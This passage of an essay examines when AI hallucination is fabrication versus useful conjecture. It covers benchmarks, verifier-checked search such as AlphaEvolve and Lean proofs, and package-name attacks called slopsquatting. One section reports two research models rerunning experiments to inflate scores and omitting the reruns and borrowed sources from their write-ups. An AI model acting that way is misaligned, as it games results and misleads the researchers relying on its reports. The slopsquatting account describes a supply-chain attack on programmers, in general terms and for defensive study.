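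Force also separates a short story from a fabrication. Fisher (2024) asked ChatGPT in October 2023 about an occasion when the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. ChatGPT described how Major stepped too close to the edge, emerged soaked and smiling in front of photographers, and joked about it in later interviews. Given the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no record of such an incident. The October answer was a fabrication, but the same text would be harmless in a comic story that nobody took for history.

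Fisher argues that a model's statements can be judged true or false when they answer a prompt that seeks facts, but not when the user asks for fiction. This gives the right result for the birthday and the story. Mixed requests are harder. A novelist who wants a scene set in Paris in 1789 expects invented characters but may also want the real price of bread, and might not notice if the model invented that too.

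Labels aren't enough, however. A model could put "perhaps" in front of every invented subtitle and never assert a falsehood, but its users would still waste time looking for papers that don't exist. The label is useful only if it reflects how much support the answer has. A doctor can investigate "perhaps a bacterium causes ulcers, since researchers have seen bacteria in the stomach", but "perhaps the subtitle is *Evolution by Any Other Name?*" is little more than a random guess.

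### Can anyone check it?

You can check a sum with a calculator in a moment and a book title in a library catalogue almost as quickly, and a stranger can tell you whether you guessed their birthday correctly. The theory that a bacterium causes ulcers took years to test. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach, and later trials showed that killing the bacterium usually stopped ulcers from coming back.

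So being easy to check doesn't make an answer a useful generalisation, because the fabricated subtitle is among the easiest to check and the bacterial theory was the hardest. Checking affects how much harm an error does. A user who looks up the subtitle loses a minute, while one who copies it into an article may mislead many readers. If a model makes up what Cleopatra was thinking on a particular morning, nobody will ever be able to correct it.

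Checkability is more useful for comparing hypotheses. The bacterial theory predicts that antibiotics will cure ulcers, and a trial could have proved it wrong. If a model had blamed ulcers on "an imbalance in the stomach", its explanation would have been compatible with almost any result. *Deep Research* suggests that researchers record testable claims in advance, each with a plan for verifying it. Doing so would immediately show that the second explanation is too vague to test.

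In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues consider both novelty and verifiability when they classify outputs that nobody can currently confirm. The two are worth separating because a judge who scored only novelty might rate an idea that nobody has tested yet the same as one too vague for any experiment to test.

### Where the criteria conflict

The table shows how the five requests fare, and which question does most to decide whether an answer is acceptable.

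| Request | Does a regularity settle it? | Possible support | Proper force | Possible check | What mostly decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | a calculation | fact | a calculator | regularity |
| Birthday | no | a record | fact | the person, or a record | support |
| Paper title | its style only | the paper or a catalogue | fact | a catalogue | support |
| Cause of a disease | only in part | biological evidence | conjecture | experiments | support, force and checking together |
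| Short story | nothing to settle | none needed | fiction | none needed | force |

The answers can conflict. Le Verrier's proposal about Mercury followed a well-tested law, was supported by calculations and could be checked by observation, yet it was false. If a model had asserted in 1859 that Vulcan existed, the statement would have been a hallucination under the falsehood definition, but also a reasonable generalisation. The only fault would have been its certainty, which the model could have corrected by calling the planet a hypothesis, without giving up the idea.

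Calling the invented birthday a guess would make the answer honest, but it would still leave the user with nothing worth investigating. A useful generalisation differs from a fabrication mainly in that it extends a pattern that there is some reason to expect still holds, although it may be wrong. A fabrication supplies a specific detail that nothing available to the model determines, and presents it as known. By this standard a fabrication can occasionally be true by accident, although defining fabrication as a kind of hallucination excludes such cases.

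People will still disagree about how much support a conjecture needs. A doctor choosing a treatment should demand far more than a laboratory choosing its next experiment, because the laboratory can discard a wrong idea with little harm. The same conjecture could therefore be a good suggestion for the laboratory but a reckless one for the doctor.

### Is all of a model's output "bullshit"?

Some philosophers would object that these distinctions give the models too much credit. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. Unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is and tries to hide it, a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Fisher's example is a visiting politician who tells a crowd that the town's people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

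Frankfurt wrote that bullshit "need not be false", in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Hicks and colleagues could therefore agree that truth alone is a poor standard. But their view would also make a model's correct answers bullshit, which could undermine the distinction between a generalisation and a fabrication.

Frankfurt also thought that bullshitters try to deceive people about what they are up to. Since a program may have no intentions, Hicks and colleagues separate "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to deceive in this way, from "soft" bullshit, which doesn't. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because it has no concern for truth.

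Fisher replies that the absence of an attitude can't be enough for bullshit. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh" without caring about anything, but it isn't bullshitting, because it hasn't said anything. If models have no intentions, perhaps they don't say anything either. Fisher therefore defines bullshit by process instead of attitude, so that a model bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether the answer is true. Models can bullshit on this account, but they don't have to, because developers can add such an assessment. Fisher thought ChatGPT's second answer about John Major looked like the result of such an assessment, although the cause of the change was unclear.

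Fisher's version of the bullshit charge is more useful here because it can apply to some of a model's answers and not others. A model has a reliable check on the result when it runs a program to add two numbers, but it may have none when it completes a paper title from memory. Engineers can do something about the answers that lack a check.

GPT-4's calibration before reinforcement learning is also evidence that a model's correct answers are not just accidents, because a process with no sensitivity to truth would be unlikely to match its confidence to its accuracy so well. But a well-calibrated model can still state "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" as fact. In such cases the accusation of indifference to truth seems fair, because the text leaves out uncertainty that the probabilities would have shown.

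Even a fair accusation of bullshitting is weak evidence about an idea's value. If a bullshitter had proposed in 1980 that bacteria cause ulcers, doctors would have had reason to distrust the source, but the theory would still have been worth testing.

### Trying to measure the difference

*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* tries to measure the difference between good and bad inventions. Its benchmark, HIC-Bench, has 100 open-ended tasks, such as designing a transport system based on quantum levitation, in which a superconductor floats above a magnet. Six models each answered every task ten times, giving 6,000 answers of at most 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words, each.

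Two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value. An answer counts as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. It counts as "defective" if it contains factual errors, contradicts itself, seriously violates scientific principles or fails to address the task. Most of the answers did not fit either category.

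The researchers compared several prompts. The standard one asked for ideas that were feasible, new, valuable and logically rigorous. A second version added short reference notes from Wikipedia. A looser version dropped the demands for feasibility and rigour, but still told the model to avoid unsupported speculation. The table gives the percentages of intelligent and defective hallucinations, in that order.

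| Model | Standard prompt | With reference notes | Looser prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 / 5.0 | 1.7 / 3.5 | 8.3 / 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 / 1.3 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 18.6 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2 / 8.7 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 6.3 / 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.0 / 1.7 | 4.8 / 1.3 | 10.4 / 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4 / 3.2 | 9.8 / 2.2 | 22.2 / 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6 / 1.2 | 49.0 / 0.2 | 71.1 / 0.3 |

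Reference notes lowered the shares of both intelligent and defective answers in every model, as the trade-off would predict. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 did the same in all five models that allowed it. But the looser prompt raised the share of intelligent answers in all six models and lowered the share of defective ones. The ideas became slightly less feasible as they became more original, with GPT-4o's feasibility score falling from 3.86 to 3.73.

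Showing the models examples of good and bad answers helped further. With these examples and the looser prompt, 21.1 percent of GPT-4o's answers were intelligent and 0.3 percent were defective. If the categories are sound, changing the prompt alone can produce more good ideas and fewer bad ones.

An "intelligent hallucination" need not contain anything false. The judges recorded separately whether an answer was a hallucination, but the test for an intelligent hallucination doesn't use that verdict, so a true, original and workable proposal would pass. One answer to the levitation task said only that working with local governments could help with regulations and urban planning. That statement is reasonable, but the answer counted as defective because it didn't address the task.

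Human reviewers classed one answer as intelligent that proposed a drug acting on two kinds of brain receptor, GABA-A and NMDA, to balance signals as a person moves between sleep and waking. The reviewers found the idea feasible in theory, but judged such precise control unrealistic with current pharmacology. By that standard, any design for something that nobody can yet build is a hallucination. If the answer presented the drug as a proposal to investigate, it was a conjecture, and it was not wrong just because the drug didn't exist.

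The benchmark also can't measure how well supported an idea is. Fifty words leave little room for evidence, and the prompts didn't ask the models to say how confident they were or how someone might test the proposal. An idea may therefore score highly because it is persuasively worded. The judges were two of the six models under test, and DeepSeek-R1, which scored highest, comes from the same company as one of the judges.

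To check the models' judgments, people reviewed 600 answers in the field of artificial intelligence. They classed 13.0 percent as "intelligent", while the models classed 14.8 percent that way. They agreed with 85.4 percent of the models' "intelligent" labels and 95.7 percent of the "defective" ones. This suggests that the models applied the categories much as people would. The agreement doesn't show that the categories separate useful falsehoods from useless ones, because the people used similar criteria.

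The researchers' combined score gives an intelligent answer 0.6 points, a defective answer 0, and one that is neither intelligent nor defective 0.4. A model that made no errors and produced no original ideas would therefore score 40 percent. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o scored 41.4 percent and GPT-4o-mini scored 38.6, so most of the models' points came from unremarkable answers.

*Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a similar division between inconsistent noise and hallucinations that are "factually novel". It argues that the valuable ones look like errors only because they conflict with established knowledge. That was true of the bacterial theory of ulcers, but countless worthless ideas also conflict with established knowledge, so the conflict doesn't show which ideas are good. A better benchmark would require each model to give its reasons, its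 confidence and an observation that would prove the idea wrong, and would score these separately from originality.

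## Does discovery need false guesses?

Le Verrier used the same method to predict the planets Neptune, which exists, and Vulcan, which doesn't, and nobody knew which prediction was right until astronomers looked. The best argument for tolerating error is that a model that made no predictions that might be wrong could not have predicted Neptune.

### Conjecture and test

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no number of observations can prove a general theory, although a single one can refute it. Scientists therefore can't derive their theories from data. They have to guess, try hard to prove their guesses wrong, and provisionally keep the ones that survive. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he wrote that knowledge progresses "by guesses, by tentative solutions to our problems, by conjectures".

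Popper also thought that the best guesses are improbable, because a theory that covers more can be wrong in more ways. "All planets move in ellipses" can't be more probable than "Mars moves in an ellipse", since it includes the claim about Mars. But the broader statement is far more useful, and astronomers can test it on every planet. A model that wrote only what was very probably true would be more likely to write the statement about Mars.

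The psychologist Donald Campbell described the process more generally in a 1960 paper, *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*. He argued that it needs a source of variation, a consistent way to select among the variants, and a way to preserve the selected ones. Variation is blind when the thinker doesn't know in advance which variant will work, even if the search isn't random. Someone who tries the keys on a ring one after another is searching systematically but blindly. Campbell accepted that existing knowledge can save a thinker many trials, but argued that any step beyond that knowledge has to be blind. Bown's account of creativity as search belongs to this tradition.

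Neither Popper's account nor Campbell's gives a reason to assert a falsehood. Popper's scientist holds a theory tentatively, and nobody presents Campbell's failed variants as answers. The failures mostly waste effort. Someone who could pick the right key immediately would gain nothing by trying the wrong ones first. But an attempt that almost works can be a useful starting point for the next one, and some AI systems depend on this.

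### How AlphaEvolve proposes, scores and keeps

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, an early system of this kind from Google DeepMind. A language model wrote short programs, and a separate evaluator ran and scored them. One task was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. A run used on the order of a million programs, and most runs never reached 512.

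AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, handles longer programs in any programming language. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person first supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes earlier programs from a database and combines them with a prompt.
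2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. The system compiles the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The system ranks the results and adds only the best correct programs to the database, where later rounds can build on them.

AlphaEvolve keeps a variety of programs in its database because a search that kept only the highest-scoring programs could get stuck on the first decent idea. It can run several separate populations, called islands, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. This variety makes up for some of the sameness that post-training produces in a model's answers.

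*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for answers, rather than programs that are answers themselves. Each call to the language model takes a lot of compute, but a good search program can then run on little compute for as long as the researchers like.

The Zarankiewicz problem, a mathematical puzzle, shows how strict an evaluator can be. The goal is to fit as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones without, for example, any two rows and two columns having ones at all four crossings. In a three-by-three grid the maximum is six, with the zeros along a diagonal. If a model proposes a grid with seven ones, a short program can test all nine ways of choosing two rows and two columns and will always find a violation. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applied an AlphaEvolve-style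 search to larger cases, where nobody knows the answer but a computer can still check every proposal exactly.

The share of candidates that fail depends on what counts as failure. Some programs crash, some break a constraint, and many work but offer no improvement. If only one program in a run of a million sets a record, the failure rate by that standard is 99.9999 percent, but the record is as good as if the model had found it on the first attempt.

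Newer systems give the model more freedom but test its results just as strictly. In AlphaEvolve, people design the search loop and the model only proposes candidates. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets an AI agent run the search itself, while a verifier still scores the results. The system periodically clears the agent's working text, which saves money and helps the agent find new ideas.

### What an unreliable verifier lets through

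A verifier is sound if it never accepts a bad candidate. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good. A sound verifier passes the good one to the user and rejects the other 999, so the user sees no false output even though the generator is wrong 99.9 percent of the time.

Now suppose that the verifier wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad candidates. About ten of the 999 get through, along with the good one, so roughly 91 percent of what the user sees is bad. In general,

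bad candidates accepted per good one = f · (1 − p) / (p · s)

where p is the share of candidates that are good, f is the share of bad ones that the verifier accepts, and s is the share of good ones it accepts. The table assumes that it accepts every good candidate, so s is 1.

| Good candidates | False-acceptance rate | Bad candidates accepted per good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | about 10 |
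| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | about 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | about 10,000 |

Generating more candidates doesn't improve the ratio of good to bad. A million candidates at the second row's rates would give the user 1,000 good ones mixed with about 9,990 bad ones. A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Two such checks that each let through 1 percent of bad candidates would together let through 0.01 percent. If both checks let through mostly the same bad candidates, the second adds little.

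A false-acceptance rate measured on ordinary candidates may also be too low for candidates produced by a search, because the search adapts to its verifier. Suppose a verifier should confirm that a curve never drops below zero, but tests only 1,000 points. A curve that dips below zero between two of those points passes, and if dipping raises its score, the search will produce more curves like it. The mathematician Terence Tao, who helped test AlphaEvolve, has described it exploiting loose verifiers in this way.

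The fourth row of the table is evidence against the idea that false guesses are valuable in themselves. With the same 1 percent verifier, a generator that is right one time in ten gives the user about one bad candidate for every eleven good ones. Improving the generator's knowledge therefore makes discovery more reliable, as long as it removes bad guesses without removing good ones. A generator that avoids risky guesses would produce fewer bad candidates but might never produce the good one.

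### Novelty without false output

Mathematics comes closest to having a sound verifier. People or AI systems write a proof as code in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a small trusted program checks every step. Several of the largest results of 2026 came from models working with Lean.

One of them concerns waves. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than in the worst case. Mathematicians proved it for two-dimensional space in 2019. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and that OpenAI had a version checked in Lean the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, which follow from local smoothing.

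The key to the proof was an auxiliary equation that the model constructed for it. Like the GPT-5.2 formula, this equation counts as a hallucination only under the grounding definition. The result was new to mathematics, and the check for errors did not remove it.

On the same day, OpenAI announced another result that contradicted what most experts believed. A basic problem in computing is to find true and false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the time this takes in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. 杨 reports that hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis was correct, but OpenAI's system proved it false and Lean accepted the proof. A grader that relied on expert opinion would probably have rejected the claim, but Lean checks only whether a conclusion follows.

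The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows how a verifier compares with human readers. It concerns whether quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions about random data while reading exponentially less of it than ordinary computers. The probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of the input, a sum of terms such as 0.5x₄ or 0.2x₁x₂. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that at least one bit substantially influences the value of such a polynomial unless the polynomial is almost constant.

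PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Each x is 0 or 1. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, flipping x₃ changes it by 0.1, and flipping x₁ changes it by 0.2, but only if x₂ is 1. An ordinary computer predicting f should therefore read x₄ first. If there is always an influential bit to read next, the computer needs to read only a few bits before the rest hardly matter. So the conjecture implies that quantum computers have no exponential advantage of this kind on most random inputs.

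In 2019 the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that turned out to be wrong. Aaronson had welcomed it in a post titled *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, which implied that the conjecture had been settled. He had not yet studied the 19 pages carefully but found them approachable and clear.

In 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its own research system on a non-public Anthropic model. By the third day, the system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Lean accepted, and it then improved the result twice. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, cited the Lean certificate and the experts who had gone through the argument as his reasons for believing the proof before he understood it. The system may have taken wrong turns in those three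 days, but Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on one.

Without such a checker, even experts need time to tell whether an answer is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that the attempts were hard to verify without expert review.

Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement and its proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the conjecture means, and the surrounding prose can be poor. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. One was a certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on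 the conjecture for many years and found the paper's citations "often irrelevant and confusing". The certificate did not cover whether the citations were appropriate.

Sometimes a paper also claims more than the checker has covered. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. Lean accepted one counterexample, but the six accompanying papers claim infinitely many, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out. The wider claim may also be true, but Lean's check of one sphere doesn't establish it.

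OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts released on 26 October as "a form of raw research data", which outside experts would help turn into understanding. A checker can confirm that a proof is correct without showing why the result holds.

### "Hallucinated" proteins

Protein designers were using "hallucination" in a different sense before ChatGPT appeared. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021), Ivan Anishchenko, David Baker and colleagues used a neural network that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. They started with random sequences, for which the network predicted no clear structure. A program then changed the sequence one amino acid at a time, tending to keep changes that made the predicted structure clearer. The researchers called the resulting proteins hallucinations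 because the network had in effect dreamed them up.

The team then made 129 of these proteins in bacteria, and 27 were well-behaved and gave measurements consistent with the predicted structures. The researchers worked out the detailed structures of three, which all closely matched the designs. About four in five designs failed the laboratory tests, but a one-in-five success rate is excellent for proteins that had never existed.

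Under the falsehood definition, these designs were not hallucinations, because each was a proposal that researchers then tested in the laboratory. People who cite this work as proof that hallucination produces discoveries are confusing two meanings of the word.

AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, can hallucinate in a sense closer to the one used for chatbots. Some stretches of natural proteins are disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) recounts the developers' report that the program could give such stretches a definite structure anyway, which is a false description of an existing protein. The program often gives these regions low confidence scores, which can warn researchers not to rely on the predicted structures.

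### Do false descriptions help drug discovery?

*Can Hallucinations Help?* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) seems to show that false statements can be useful in themselves. The researchers used language models to predict the properties of molecules, an early step in finding drugs. Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string, such as CCO for ethanol. The researchers asked language models to describe molecules from these strings, and the descriptions often contained errors. They then added each description to the prompt when a model had to classify that molecule.

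In tests of seven models on five datasets, the added descriptions significantly improved some models' predictions. Falcon3-Mamba-7B beat all the baselines with the hallucinated text. Descriptions written by GPT-4o gave the most consistent gains. The researchers identified more than 18,000 "beneficial hallucinations" and found that false statements about a molecule's structure had the greatest effect. They suggest that such statements may make the model more confident.

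These results show that the added text can help, but not that its falsehoods are the reason. A description can get one ring of atoms wrong and still correctly identify the molecule as an acid that dissolves in water. The model may benefit from the correct part despite the error. The advantage of GPT-4o's descriptions fits this explanation, since GPT-4o was a strong general model and probably got more of the chemistry right. Temperature also had little effect, which is some evidence that extra randomness wasn't responsible.

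The count of 18,000 also needs to be compared with the number of right answers that became wrong. Suppose a model classifies 100,000 molecules and gets 60,000 right. Meaningless text that reverses one answer in ten at random would correct about 4,000 errors and spoil about 6,000 right answers. Collecting only the corrections would yield 4,000 "beneficial" texts, even though the model got worse overall. Yuan and colleagues did find overall gains for some models, but individual successes can't explain those gains.

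Researchers could test this directly by correcting the false statements in each description, changing nothing else, and classifying the molecules again. If accuracy fell, the false statements had been helping; if it stayed the same or rose, something else in the text was responsible. They could also give each molecule a description written for a different one. If those descriptions worked equally well, their content would hardly matter.

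Even if falsehoods in the description did help, that would not be a reason to show them to a chemist. The chemist wants the prediction, which a laboratory can test. A system could generate the description, use it to make the prediction and then delete it.

### When nothing reliable checks the guess

In AI research, a test score is often the only quick check, and scores are noisy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave two models a realistic version of this problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new post-training technique. The researchers compared the results with those of a technique that people had recently published and neither model had seen.

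Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35 percent of the gain from the human technique, but made training much slower. After adjusting for this and excluding gains from repeated runs, the researchers put the figure at 15 percent. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments and reported the better results. Training involves chance, so even a useless method's score varies slightly from run to run. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. AlphaEvolve also keeps the best of many attempts, but a grid of zeros and ones that passes an exact test will pass it every time. When scores are noisy, keeping the best attempt partly selects for luck, and only a fresh run can show how much of the gain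 is real.

The models' working notes show they recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. In the final write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and Sol left its own out. Both models also described their methods in detail as though they were new and effective, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

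Owen and Bye found that the write-ups misled mainly by leaving things out, and were not directly untrue. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which reduces the value of having a model do the research. The models' tendency to mislead did not make them more inventive.

Two newer models had probably seen the human technique in training, but neither fully matched its score. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method derived from a partial copy of the technique, but its write-up didn't mention the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. Good guesses are therefore only part of discovery, since someone also has to implement them well enough to learn whether they work.

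*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly warns against judging progress only by tasks where success is easy to verify. Agents have advanced quickly on such tasks, but much research involves deciding what to measure and whether the measurement means anything.

In biology, a generated falsehood can also become part of the evidence. The computational biologist Thomas Burger, whose work Öz reports, distinguishes between testing a model's output as an idea and using it as data. If a model selects the wrong molecule for a laboratory test, researchers lose time and money, but the test can still show that the molecule doesn't work. When a model fills in missing measurements or generates artificial patients, any falsehoods enter the data researchers would otherwise use to detect them.

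Suppose researchers measure a protein in ten patients before and after a treatment. The average change equals one standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to move an average. Even if the treatment did nothing, a change at least that large would occur about a third of the time. The researchers then use a model to generate 90 more patients who resemble the first ten, and analyse all 100 as if they were real. The average and the spread stay about the same, but the standard error shrinks by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The same change now equals about 3.2 standard errors, which chance would produce less than twice in 1,000 trials, so the result looks like a discovery even though nobody has measured anything new.

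Burger thinks that a hallucination could lead to a real discovery, as laboratory accidents sometimes have, but that the finding would need the same validation as any other. Validating the protein finding would mean treating 90 more real patients.

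## Should code completion and news tools be purely factual?

The simplest reply to the claim that eliminating hallucination would also eliminate creativity is that some tools don't need creativity. This reply holds even if the two are inseparable. A news digest has no use for originality, and a code-completion tool, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, seems to have little. People don't use either tool to discover anything. Developers could therefore put a dull, factual model in both without taking away anything users wanted.

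Errors also do more harm in these tools than in a brainstorm. Someone who asks for ten story ideas expects to discard most of them, but readers of a news digest rarely check it, because anyone with time to check every sentence could read the original articles instead.

The argument is right that people who use code completion and news tools don't want made-up facts. But it also depends on the premise that they want only facts, which is doubtful for news and clearly wrong for code.

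### Which parts of a program have to be true?

Most of a program is neither true nor false, because a program is a list of instructions, such as "Sort these prices". But instructions can depend on facts. For example, an instruction to load a piece of software works only if that software exists.

Suppose a programmer has a file of products and types the comment "smallest difference between any two prices". A completion tool might suggest this Python code:

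```python
import pandas as pd

def smallest_gap(path):
    prices = pd.read_csv(path)["price"].sort_values()
    return prices.diff().min()
```

The code loads pandas, a popular package of ready-made code for handling tables. It then reads the file, sorts the prices, subtracts each price from the next and returns the smallest difference.

| Part | Status | What decides whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
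| `pandas` | must match the world | the public registry of Python packages |
| `read_csv`, `sort_values`, `diff`, `min` | must match the world | the version of pandas on this computer |
| `"price"` | must match the world | the column heading in the programmer's file |
| sorting, then comparing neighbours | devised | whether it gives the right answer, and how fast |
| the names `smallest_gap` and `prices` | devised | whether other people can follow the code |
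| counting two equal prices as a gap of zero | devised | what the programmer meant |

Comparing every pair of 10,000 products would take 49,995,000 subtractions. Sorting the prices puts the closest two next to each other, so 9,999 subtractions are enough. Sorting first is an old trick, but the model had to match it to this problem. The five lines as a whole may well be new, and many longer completions certainly are, because they combine one programmer's file, names and purpose. A tool that could only repeat published code would be useless for most of the work.

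Getting the factual parts right isn't enough either. If the model had left out the sorting, every name in the code would still be real and the program would still run, but for prices of 5, 9 and 6 it would return −3 instead of 1. Willison has called hallucinations in code "the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes", and this example supports him. An invented function usually stops the program the first time someone runs it, while the missing sort produces a wrong number with no warning.

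Some errors come from outdated facts. The pandas library had a function called `append` for adding rows to a table until version 2.0 removed it in 2023. A model that suggests `append` today is repeating something that was true when people wrote its training data.

### Invented packages and the people who register them

Package names are an exception to Willison's rule, because a stranger can publish a real package under a name that a model invented. Programmers install packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and anyone with an email address can add to them.

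An attacker can exploit the package names that a model invents by asking a popular model thousands of coding questions and noting which packages in the answers don't exist. The attacker registers one of those names and uploads malicious code under it. Later, a programmer asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package, which runs the attacker's code on the programmer's computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The model's suggestion becomes dangerous only once the attacker registers the package, which also makes the implied claim that the package exists true.

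*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of the problem. In it, 16 models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript in response to popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and questions written by a model. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those named by open-source models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. The attack depends on invented names recurring, and 43 percent of them did so across several queries, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'* (2025).

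Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Across 199,840 answers, the share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6 to 5.0 percent by model, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested, had caught up with the others at 4.8 percent. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach customers of several companies at once. More than half of the 104 were one character away from the name of a real package.

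Attackers have made little use of invented package names so far. Of 2,282 such names, someone registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The study covers models answering from memory, and an agent that looks up each package before using it should do better.

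Even checking whether a package exists is easy to get wrong. Churilov's first published invention rates were too high, partly because they included correct code. Programs often load a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, a programmer installs PyYAML but writes `import yaml`. After Churilov corrected this and other mistakes and checked every name against the live registries, each model's rate fell by about a fifth.

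Some attempts to reduce hallucination have increased it. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared several methods on eight models, some of them very small. With ordinary sampling, 24.7 percent of the Python packages the models named did not exist. Always picking the most likely token lowered this only to 19.3 percent, while retrieval lowered it to 11.5 percent. DoLa, which contrasts a model's layers, raised it to 32.3 percent, although the total number of packages also changed, which makes the rates harder to compare. In the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, DoLa had mostly made programs slightly less varied. A developer who used it for code completion might therefore get less varied code and more invented packages.

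A more direct approach is to control only the part of the output that has to be factual. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented packages by monitoring the model while it writes. Registries publish their package names, so a program can in principle block any token that would lead to an unlisted name and leave the rest of the output unconstrained. In the pricing example, it would block a misspelling of pandas without affecting the decision to sort.

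Checking a name against a list of real packages doesn't show whether it is the right package. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the packages their detector flagged were already on PyPI as poor imitations of well-known projects. One was `pil`, which a model can easily tell a user to install by mistake because programs load the image library Pillow under the name PIL. Raj and Sahu therefore added a second check that uses a package's name and registry record to estimate whether it is genuine.

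### Inventions that became features

Soundslice, a website for learning music, has a scanner that turns photographs of sheet music into playable music. In 2025 its founder noticed people uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written in ordinary typed characters. ChatGPT had been telling people to import the tablature into Soundslice to hear it, although the site had never supported it. The company built the feature to meet the demand, as Holovaty (2025) describes in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*. Holovaty was glad to help users but uneasy about it, and asked whether a company should really develop features "in response to misinformation".

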